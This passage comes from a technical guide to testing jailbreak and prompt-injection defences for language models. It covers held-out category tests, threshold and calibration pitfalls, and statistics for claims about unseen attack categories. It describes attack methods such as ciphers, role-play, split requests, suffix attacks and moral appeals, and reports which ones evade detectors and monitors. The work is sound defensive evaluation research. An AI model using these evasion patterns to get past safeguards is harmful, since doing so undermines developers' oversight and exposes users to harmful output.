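Suppose v is 60% and c is 98%, which gives a success rate of 41.2%. More examples of visible harm might raise c to 99%, but that would only lower the success rate to 40.6%. If the developer instead let the filter read more of the conversation and v rose to 90%, the success rate would fall to 11.8% with c still at 98%.

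Anthropic's earlier guards missed scattered requests and disguised answers because one guard read only the prompt and another read only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues then had one guard read the answer together with the prompt. They did not need special training data, because the guard they already used for prompts also worked on whole exchanges.

Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. This evidence is suggestive at best, because even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The two systems also protected different language models, although the researchers do not expect that to have affected the comparison much.

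A defence that reads activations can miss jailbreaks, because they often weaken the internal signal of harm. Yu and colleagues address this by training the model to refuse even after it loses its clearest signal. The method's failures in Italian and slang suggest that the remaining signals also depend on the kind of language in the training data.

Sometimes the request itself is ambiguous. In the test of Anthropic's prototype, one of the most successful strategies was to reword a harmful question until it looked like ordinary science, although Sharma and colleagues think that many of the resulting answers were less useful than their scores implied. Decoding does not help with such a request because nothing in it is encoded. Adding more attack categories would not settle where permitted science ends, so the developer has to decide that and then collect examples from both sides of the line.

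An attack that hides the harm to get past the filter may also produce a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. When they used two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, the score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But the difference between these two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the score by less.

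A developer can also add a second defence that makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe combined with a small guard model against a pair of guard models, using about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was never used in training. The probe's scores correlated less with the guard's than the two guards' scores did with each other. The probe and guard together stopped more attacks than the two guards and used less compute, although the probe and the guards had trained on data from the same source.

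## Testing a defence on a category it never saw

A developer cannot test a defence on attacks that do not exist yet, but can leave a known category of attack out of training and then test the defence on it. For example, to find out how a filter for the word "purple" would have handled the first ciphers, the developer trains it on stage plays, radio interviews and false authority, then tests it on ciphers. A held-out category test repeats this for each category in turn. The attacks are fixed, so the test does not measure how well the defence works against an attacker who adapts.

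The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose the unit to hold out: a dataset, an attack method or a whole category of related methods.
2. Remove near-duplicates, and keep every harmful request on one side of the split.
3. Train the defence from the start without the held-out unit.
4. Fix the blocking threshold before looking at the test data.
5. Measure the attack success rate and the false positive rate, and report them for every unit separately.
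6. Repeat with each unit held out in turn, and with different random draws of the training data.

### What to hold out

Most tests of classifiers use random splits. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles the data, divides it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, until every part has served as the test. Shuffling gives almost every test attack close relatives in the training data. Holding out something larger removes some of those relatives:

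| Held out | What training and test can still share | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Source, method and category | Success on more of the same |
| A dataset | Method and category | Success on known attacks from a new source |
| An attack method | Source and related methods | Success on a new variant |
| A whole category | Source | Success on a new category |

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much random splits overstate a detector's performance. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, but the datasets and code are public. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text.

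Fomin trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a probe ranks a malicious prompt above a harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

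Six of the datasets come with official test sets, but using them did not prevent this problem. The AUC on those test sets was 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

A probe can do well on a random split by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them is enough to label its prompts correctly. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

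To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that ideally stand for one concept each. If w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ its weight after training without dataset i, then

retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, meaning that it lost more than half its weight when one particular dataset was missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure depends on the cut-off chosen, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7. Deleting the Llama shortcuts barely changed the AUC, so they are a symptom of the problem and not a proven cause. The best of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

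Fomin then held out whole categories. The table shows the share of prompts that the probe classified correctly:

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The only large fall was for plain harmful requests, which contain no attack. The two datasets in that category have similar activations, so training the probe on either one had helped it with the other.

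The good result for jailbreaks probably overstates how well the probe handles an unseen category. Fomin's jailbreak category consists of two datasets, but at least two of the benchmark's mixed collections also contain jailbreaks, and Fomin does not report removing those. If they stayed in the training data, the probe had already seen jailbreaks before the test.

The dataset chosen to represent a category can matter more than the category itself. With one dataset held out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of the plain harmful requests in one dataset and 42.8% in the other. A test of a category should therefore draw on several datasets.

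### Why related methods have to go together

In an October 2025 study, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, held out attack methods instead. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Under random splits it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. They then trained it five more times, each time without one type of jailbreak:

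| Held-out type | Related types left in training | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model must act as a superior model | Yes | 100% |
| The prompt claims a special access mode | Yes | 100% |
| The model must simulate being jailbroken | Yes | 96% |
| The model must play a character | Yes | 96% |
| The prompt gives a moral reason to comply | No | 92% |

The first three types all belong to a group called privilege escalation. When the researchers held out one, the classifier still trained on the other two and learned much of what it needed from them. The training data also included prompts similar to character role-play, such as those set in a game. Only the moral appeal formed a group of its own, so it alone tests a new category. The classifier missed 8% of the moral appeal prompts, compared with 1.7% of jailbreaks under random splits. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct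 a strategy is, the more likely it is to escape detection.

The evidence for that trend is thin. The labelled data contained only ten moral appeals, and a classifier with just over 80% accuracy labelled the rest of the data, so some moral appeals may have stayed in training under another label. About 95% of the jailbreaks came from a single earlier collection. Holding out a type removed its strategy but left that collection's style in the training data, so the 92% may partly reflect that style.

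Holding out one category can understate the attack success rate on unseen attacks if a similar category stays in training. In the invented transfer matrix for "purple", a defence fitted on radio interviews let through 6% of stage plays, and the next best, fitted on false authority, let through 18%. Suppose that a defence trained on several categories does as well as the best of those separate defences. Its attack success rate on plays is then 6% if the developer holds out only the plays, and 18% if the developer holds out the interviews too. The higher figure is the right estimate for a time when nobody had yet thought of asking the model to act. The developer should decide which categories to group together before testing, because regrouping afterwards can change the result from one figure to the other.

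*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from held-out families, with no false positives. But the attacks in all four families are meant to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. The result is good evidence of transfer between methods that share a goal. Transfer can be far worse between less similar attacks, as it was for Kirch and colleagues' probes.

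### Keeping training and test apart

The training data can contain near-duplicates of a held-out attack, in which case the defence has in effect already seen it. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes how a vendor finds near-duplicates when testing its own product. The program cuts every prompt into overlapping strings of five characters. For each pair of prompts, it divides the number of distinct strings they share by the number that appear in either. If the result is at least 0.8, the two prompts join the same group, and the whole group goes to one side of the split.

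When a dataset is held out, copies of its prompts can remain in other datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had an exact copy in another dataset. All of these prompts were harmless, so the copies could make the false positive rate look too low but could not make attack detection look better than it was.

The same harmful request can appear inside a play in the training set and in cipher in the test set, and comparing the text of the two sets will not catch the overlap. The developer should therefore divide the harmful requests between training and test before putting them into attacks. Synthetic variants belong in the same set as the attack they imitate. The developer also has to check the variants, because a language model asked to vary a stage play might write some of the lines in cipher.

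A test set can also contain many prompts but only one request. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that all 500 jailbreaks in a public set made the same request, each combining a fixed template with an automatically found suffix. They built a replacement with 850 different requests, which showed that the original set had overstated one detector's performance on two of the four models tested. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.851 on Llama 3 and from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna, but hardly changed on the other two.

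Holding out a category means making every choice without it, including which layer of the model a probe reads. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. When comparing four models, Fomin used the layer with the highest held-out accuracy in each, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger than the reported 8.0 to 16.5 points. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on a second held-out category and using the first only for the final test.

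### Why a good ranking is not enough

AUC measures how well a filter ranks attacks above harmless prompts, but an operator has to choose one threshold for blocking. Suppose a filter scores every attack in a new category above 94% of harmless prompts and below the other 6%. Its AUC is 0.94, but it catches none of the attacks at a threshold that blocks 5% of harmless prompts and all of them at a threshold that blocks 7%.

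Tehabsim and colleagues found cases very close to this. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. One was the detector based on manifold trajectory kinetics, which needs no jailbreak examples. All twelve families were therefore new to it. The researchers set its threshold to block about 5% of real users' harmless prompts:

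| Attack family | Model | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates evolved by a program | Llama 2 | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| Fixed template with a suffix | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Fixed template with a suffix | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Templates evolved by a program | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |

On Llama 2, the suffix attack scored just below the threshold, so raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have increased detection from 11.4% to 100%. The researchers also tested a stricter false positive limit of 1%, which is closer to what a busy service can tolerate. At that limit, the detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught an average of 17.4% of attacks across the twelve families. The best result for any of the four detectors on any model was 41.6%.

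The harmless prompts used to set the threshold matter as much as the attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold using Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written for training models, the same detector blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts instead of the intended 5%. On Llama 2, the average detection rate was 96.5% with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with a threshold set on real traffic.

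A threshold can also turn out too strict. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set each detector's threshold to block 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then tested it unchanged on other kinds of attack. One detector was a general language model asked whether a text contained a prompt injection. On documents with a hidden instruction to change the form of the answer, such as the language it was written in, the detector had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so its threshold could have been less strict.

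Biswas attributes this failure entirely to the threshold. That is plausible but unproven, because Biswas does not report how many attacks the model would have caught if the threshold had been reset for the new documents. A model can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still catch almost no attacks at a low false positive rate, as happened with the suffix attacks.

Biswas did reset the threshold for three purpose-built detectors, using the harmless documents from the new test. They still missed between 96% and 100% of the same attacks, so no threshold with an acceptable false positive rate would have made them effective. Biswas used the detectors as released, without controlling what they had trained on, so the experiment tests whether a threshold carries over and is not a clean test of unseen categories.

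The result at the frozen threshold is the one to report, since nobody can adjust a threshold for an attack that has not happened yet. A developer can compare it with the result after resetting the threshold to diagnose a failure. If resetting the threshold removes most of the failure, the defence needs better harmless data for setting it. If not, the defence has not learned to recognise the attack.

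Operators also cannot tell from a detector's scores that it is missing attacks. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the prompts it gives a 10% probability of attack are attacks. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual shares. On one set of injected documents, a detector from Meta had a calibration error of only 0.062, but on the attacks alone the error was 0.907, meaning that the detector gave them an average probability of about 9%.

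The overall calibration error is low because attacks made up only 7.2% of the set, which contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every document a probability of zero would have had an overall error of 0.072, almost as low as the real detector's. Biswas also found that the purpose-built detectors gave the attacks they missed average probabilities of roughly 0.1% to 0.7%, so sending only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not have caught them.

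### Reporting every category and repeating the test

An average across categories can hide a failure on one of them. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether adding a short instruction after a user's prompt helps a probe, holding out one dataset at a time. With an instruction to read carefully, the average AUC on Llama 3.1 8B changed by less than half a point, but the AUC rose on two datasets and fell from 83 to 63 points on attempts to extract a password. They compared every dataset's attacks with the same pool of harmless prompts, so easier harmless prompts could not raise one dataset's score above another's.

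Separate results for each category also show whether improving detection of one has worsened detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples that their main detector uses for comparison with prompts in the style of the suffix attack, and reset the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the suffix attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds a category to the training data therefore has to run the whole test again.

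Random choices can matter just as much. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the detector's comparison examples, detection of the suffix attack on Mistral varied from 0% to 100%. They also ran the complete detector with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix such choices. The published seed ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the detector's developers chose that seed, but a single published run can be unrepresentative.

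### How the test can still mislead

Five problems can make a held-out result look better than it should, and each leaves a sign that a developer can check for:

| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| Leakage through pretraining | The defence does much worse on newly written attacks of the same kind |
| Shared harmful requests | Attack success rises when the same attacks carry new requests |
| Source formatting | The defence blocks harmless text in the source's format, or misses the same attack in another format |
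| Threshold tuned on the test data | Each test set has a different best threshold, and results fall when one threshold covers them all |
| Refusal of anything unusual | The defence blocks harmless requests in the held-out form about as often as attacks |

Leakage through pretraining is the hardest kind to rule out. A developer can remove ciphers from the data used to fit a guard model, but the underlying language model may already have been trained on text about published ciphers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The guard with the best overall accuracy scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, while another guard's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

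Young suggests that contaminated training data may explain the drop. But many of the new prompts disguised requests as business or research tasks, so they may also have been harder. A cleaner comparison would use new prompts that follow the same methods as the public ones, or a model that finished training before the test existed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) included a Llama model whose data ended six months before the release of AgentDojo, a test of injections against AI agents. The Llama model caught 55.3% of the injections and a newer model caught 57.4%, so there was little sign of contamination in that case.

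A detector's score can collapse on new data for reasons other than leakage. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI detector had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and a score of 0 on an unseen set. But the unseen set consists of plain harmful and harmless requests, while the detector is built to detect prompt injections. Fomin found that it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but no plain harmful requests. It may therefore have scored 0 only because it was not built for the kind of request in the test.

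The format of an attack can matter more than whether a detector has trained on it. Liu set fifteen detectors to a false positive rate of 1%. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from a third collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the collection's instructions inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the ones it had not. PIGuard had learned what BIPIA inputs look like, and training on the attack text did not help when the format changed.

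Harmless rewrites can expose the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful part of harmful requests with something innocent but kept the sentence pattern. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to break the pattern, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, which also suggests that the data can be sorted without understanding the requests.

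Researchers commonly tune the threshold on the test data, and careful ones say so. Liu set each detector's threshold on the same harmless texts used to evaluate that detector, and notes that this favours the detectors. Goehausen and Sousa describe their own comparisons with competitors as "double-dipping" for a similar reason. The effect can be large because the best threshold varies between datasets. In Fomin's experiments, it ranged from 0.01 for two datasets to 0.73 for another.

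In an early experiment, Biswas trained a detector on standalone prompts and found that it rejected anything unusual. When tested on documents, it flagged nearly all of them, whether or not they contained an injection, and its AUROC was about 0.62. Without harmless documents in the test, the detector would have appeared to transfer almost perfectly to a new category.

Like a transfer matrix, the test needs harmless requests in the same form as the attacks. The developer must keep these requests out of both the training data and the data used to set the threshold, because the deployed filter won't have seen harmless ciphers before the first users send them. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks are hard to classify even for a filter trained on the attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measured false positives on harmless prompts that resemble injections. When set to catch at least half of the attacks,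 one fine-tuned detector flagged at least 15.5% of these harmless prompts, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

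## How many categories and attempts a claim needs

A held-out category test shows how a defence did on particular categories, but developers usually want to make a claim about categories nobody has invented yet. The strength of that claim depends mostly on the number of categories tested, and much less on the number of attempts in each.

Take an invented data set. A developer trains a filter for the word "purple" on 12 attack categories, with 40 attacks from each, and keeps ten other categories for testing. Before the test, the developer freezes the threshold and decides that the filter fails on a category if more than 10% of attempts get through. Each category gets 100 attempts:

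| Category | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got through | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 46 |

The filter let through 66 of 1,000 attempts, or 6.6%. It passed nine categories and failed on J, which is ciphers.

### Why the categories are the sample

A thousand attempts measure the filter's performance on these ten categories quite precisely, but provide far less evidence about its performance on an eleventh. The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure has a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions would have given a different score.

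For out-of-category transfer, the developer samples categories from the wider population. Another thousand ciphers would improve the estimate for ciphers but provide no information about the next category.

### The limit after a clean result

Suppose the developer had tested only categories A to H, where the filter never failed, and let f be the share of all future categories on which it would fail. If the tested categories are a random sample of those to come, the filter has a probability of 1 − f of passing each one and (1 − f)^8 of passing all eight. The probability of a clean result would be only 0.4% if f were 50%, but 17% if f were 20%, so a clean result does not rule out an f of 20%.

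The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which the probability of a clean result falls to 5%. For k categories,

(1 − f)^k = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

With k = 8, 0.05^(1/8) is 0.69 and the limit is 31%. After one failure, the developer instead finds the f at which the probability of at most one failure is 5%:

| Categories tested | Limit if none failed | Limit if one failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
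| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 17 | 16% | 25% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

The MLCommons taxonomy has eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. A defence that passed a test on every category could therefore still fail on up to 31% of new categories. Counting the mechanisms separately seems to lower this limit to 16%, but mechanisms in the same category resemble each other, so they are not independent draws.

Surgeons use a shortcut for the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n as the upper limit on the risk of a complication that has not occurred in n patients, for n above 30. For 59 categories the shortcut gives 5.1%, which is close to the exact limit, but for eight it gives 37.5% instead of 31%. Some statisticians use 0.025 in place of 0.05, as the University of York's *single event* does for a two-sided interval.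 That raises the limit for eight categories to 37%, so whoever makes a claim should state which of the two values they used.

The developer of the invented filter could defend this claim: "At a fixed threshold, the filter failed on one of ten categories absent from its training. If future categories resemble these, it will fail on at most 39% of them, with 95% confidence." To lower that limit to 5%, the developer would need to test 93 categories, with only one failure among them.

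### How many attempts settle one category

This calculation uses attempts only to decide whether a category passed. Suppose a category is failing if its true attack success rate is 10% or more, and passes the test only if none of 29 independent attempts succeeds. A failing category would then pass by luck at most 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). Allowing for such mistakes raises the limit after ten clean categories from 26% to 27%, so going from 29 attempts per category to a million would lower the limit by only about one percentage point.

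Rarer failures take more attempts to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that when the true harm rate is 1%, it takes 299 independent attempts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful output below 5%. When the rate is 0.1%, it takes 2,995. A developer who cannot tolerate even a 1% attack success rate therefore needs about 300 attempts in every category, with no successful attacks.

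### When the tested categories are not a random sample

All of these limits assume that the next category is like a random draw from the same pool as the tested ones. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) calls the formal version of this condition hierarchical exchangeability. Roughly, it means that the new category could have appeared anywhere in the sequence of tested categories. The Good–Turing estimate relies on a similar assumption about individual attacks.

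There are good reasons to doubt it for jailbreaks. Developers test the categories they know, which are the ones people found first. New categories often appear because defences have started to block the old ones, so the new ones may be harder to stop. Kaur points out that a test that finds no failures puts no limit on harm in deployment unless we assume some link between the test and deployment, because the failures could all lie in a region the test hardly covers.

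Held-out categories also provide less evidence than their number suggests when they are closely related to the training categories, as those in Hawkins and colleagues' test were. A defence could pass on ten such categories without showing much about how it would perform on an unrelated eleventh.

The hypothetical developer tests one finished filter on ten categories left out of its training. Holding out each of k categories in turn means training a different filter for each test, on mostly the same data. The formula is then only approximate, because the k results are not fully independent and none of the k filters is the one deployed.

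### What a thousand attempts are worth

An average such as the 6.6% also depends on the number of categories, because attempts in the same category tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

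ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

If ρ is 0, knowing an attempt's category does not help predict whether it gets through. If ρ is 1, all attempts in a category have the same result, so a hundred of them provide no more information than one.

Let σ² be the variance of a single attempt's result, counting a success as 1 and a blocked attempt as 0. If n attempts were independent, their average would have a variance of σ²/n. But each attempt is correlated with the m − 1 others in its category, which adds (m − 1)ρ for every attempt:

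variance of the average = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the invented data, ρ is 0.3, n is 1,000 and m is 100. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, so the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 33 independent ones.

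More attempts in the same ten categories would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of categories divided by ρ, which here is 33.3. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) describe the same limit in medicine, where researchers can recruit more patients but not more clinics. They suggest checking, before a study starts, whether the number of independent observations it would need, multiplied by ρ, exceeds the number of groups available. If it does, no group size will be large enough. A developer who wants the precision of 100 independent attempts at ρ = 0.3 therefore needs more than 30 categories.

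### Error bars that respect categories

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for model evaluations with related questions. The usual standard error assumes that results are independent. The clustered version adds a term for every pair of results in the same group, which makes the standard error larger when results in a group tend to deviate from the average in the same direction. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the usual one was 0.44.

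For the invented filter, the usual standard error is 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 5.1% to 8.1%. The clustered error is 4.2 points, which gives an interval from −1.6% to 14.8%. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty much better, but it includes negative attack success rates, which are impossible. The formula treats the average as normally distributed, and ten categories are too few for that. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model in which every group has its own success rate.

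Another method, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly draws whole categories at random with replacement, recalculates the average each time, and uses the spread of those averages to set an interval. *Beyond Detection* (2026) does this with 20 families of social-engineering scenarios, and warns that its intervals describe variation across its own scenarios and do not guarantee performance in deployment.

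In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for a run of prompts unlike any known attack method, and added it to an existing jailbreak detector. On average, the combination stopped 7.4 percentage points more of the successful attacks than the detector alone. The test contained 1,729 successful attacks, but the researchers bootstrapped by resampling the ten held-out attack methods, which gave an interval from 3.3 to 11.8 points. Treating every attack as independent would have made the interval roughly a third as wide.

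The bootstrap can also give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time, compared with 85% for the bootstrap intervals.

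Qiu got better intervals by estimating ρ from separate problems and widening the usual interval to match. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time when the problems came from fewer templates. A developer could do something similar with results from earlier filters, if those results cover enough categories.

A small pilot is risky because it can miss a category like J in the invented data, on which the filter fails almost half the time. Without J, ρ would be about 0.01 instead of 0.3, and the remaining 900 attempts would seem to be worth about 400 independent ones. The results from the other nine categories give no sign that a category like J exists.

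### Why the two calculations should stay apart

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the formula for a clean result, because the formula applies only to a whole number of independent trials and the effective sample size only describes the variance of an average. If the filter had blocked all 1,000 attempts, treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the average attack success rate, while using the effective sample size of 33 would give about 9%.

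Kaur suggests a beta-binomial model instead, which gives each category its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ fixed at 0.3, the limit is 3.2%. But a test in which nothing gets through contains no information about ρ, so its value has to come from elsewhere, and the result also depends on the assumed distribution. The category-level limit of 26% needs neither assumption, although it applies to something different, the share of categories that might fail.

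Repeated answers to one prompt are another kind of group. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience.

### Dividing a test budget

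Suppose that finding a new category costs the invented developer $600 and each attempt costs $5. Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, give a formula for dividing a budget between therapy groups and patients. Applied to attacks, it is

attempts per category = √((c/s) · (1 − ρ)/ρ)

where c is the cost of a category and s the cost of an attempt. With ρ = 0.3, this gives about 17 attempts per category. The original test cost $11,000. The same money pays for 17 attempts in each of 16 categories, which have an effective sample size of 47 instead of 33. Because ρ is uncertain, Candel and van Breukelen advise planning for its largest plausible value, which favours still more categories with fewer attempts in each.

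This division works for estimating the average. But to decide with reasonable confidence whether each category's attack success rate is below 10%, the developer needs at least 29 attempts per category, and at 29 the budget covers 14 categories.

### A learning curve with two axes

Developers face a similar choice with training data, between more examples of each category and more categories. A learning curve shows how error falls as training data increase, and here it needs an axis for each. The developer can draw one without buying more data, by training on subsets of the data already collected.

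The invented developer trains filters on 3, 6 and all 12 training categories, with 10, 20 and 40 examples of each, and resets every filter to the same false positive rate. To reduce the influence of luck, the developer repeats the smaller runs with different random selections of categories and averages the results. Each cell shows the average attack success rate on test categories A to J:

| Training categories | 10 examples each | 20 examples each | 40 examples each |
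|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| 6 | 15% | 13% | 12% |
| 12 | 9.4% | 7.3% | 6.6% |

The table can be plotted with the number of categories on the horizontal axis, attack success on the vertical axis, and one line for each number of examples. The lines fall steeply, which means that new categories help, and they are close together, which means that extra examples help little.

Going from 40 to 80 examples in all 12 categories would take 480 new attacks and cost $2,400. The same money would buy three new categories with 40 examples each. The last doubling of examples multiplied attack success by 0.90, so another should lower it from 6.6% to about 6.0%. The last doubling of categories multiplied attack success by 0.55. Three more categories are about a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so they should lower it to about 5.4%. The developer should add categories unless finding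 each one costs more than about $1,400.

That forecast assumes that the trend continues and that the new categories are as useful as the old ones. It could also depend on a single test category, because J accounts for 46 of the 66 successful attacks, so the developer should also plot the curve for each test category. Comparing two filters category by category removes some of the noise. Miller recommends a similar approach for comparing models on the same questions. If the developer uses categories A to J to decide what to buy, or adds ciphers to the training data, the final claim will need fresh test categories.

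Robotics researchers have drawn curves of this kind. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations in a robot's training. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), performance in that study levelled off at about 50 demonstrations for each pairing of place and object. On a water-pouring task, the score rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) found that robots navigated new places better after training in more locations, but that more data from the same locations had a negligible effect.

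The variety in the training examples has to match the kind of novelty the defence will face. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on one object in more scenes raised success in unseen scenes by 31 or 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. The gain did not carry over to unseen objects, where both methods fell below the original model and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. By analogy, a developer should not expect adding harm topics to protect against new attack categories.

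Robots do not face an opponent, so these results only suggest what a jailbreak curve might look like. Obidov and colleagues found almost no benefit from mixing kinds of attack when the disguises left the request readable, which is a good reason to measure the curve for each defence.

### Attackers who do not sample at random

The category-level limit applies to a new category drawn at random, but an adaptive attacker looks for one that works. Suppose a filter passes 59 held-out categories but actually fails on 5% of all categories, the most that this result allows. An attacker who tries 14 unrelated new categories has a 51% chance of finding one that works. Once an attacker discovers ciphers, the relevant success rate against the invented filter is 46% rather than the 6.6% average.

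*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers.

A held-out test measures whether a defence trained on some categories of attack also works on others, when nobody has targeted its weaknesses. An adaptive test checks whether someone who studies the defence can get past it by any route, including a category it was trained on. A defence can pass a held-out test and still fail an adaptive one if, for example, an attacker finds a stronger version of a familiar attack. It can also pass an adaptive test because the testers never thought of ciphers, then fail on ciphers in a held-out test. Replaying stored attacks cannot replace an adaptive test. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers could not react when the monitor intervened.

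A trial also means something different in the two tests. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial, because the prompts form a single campaign. Ten campaigns count as ten trials only if different people run them without sharing what they learn. If all ten fail, the same formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance that another campaign of the same kind succeeds. That limit doesn't apply to more skilled or better-funded attackers.

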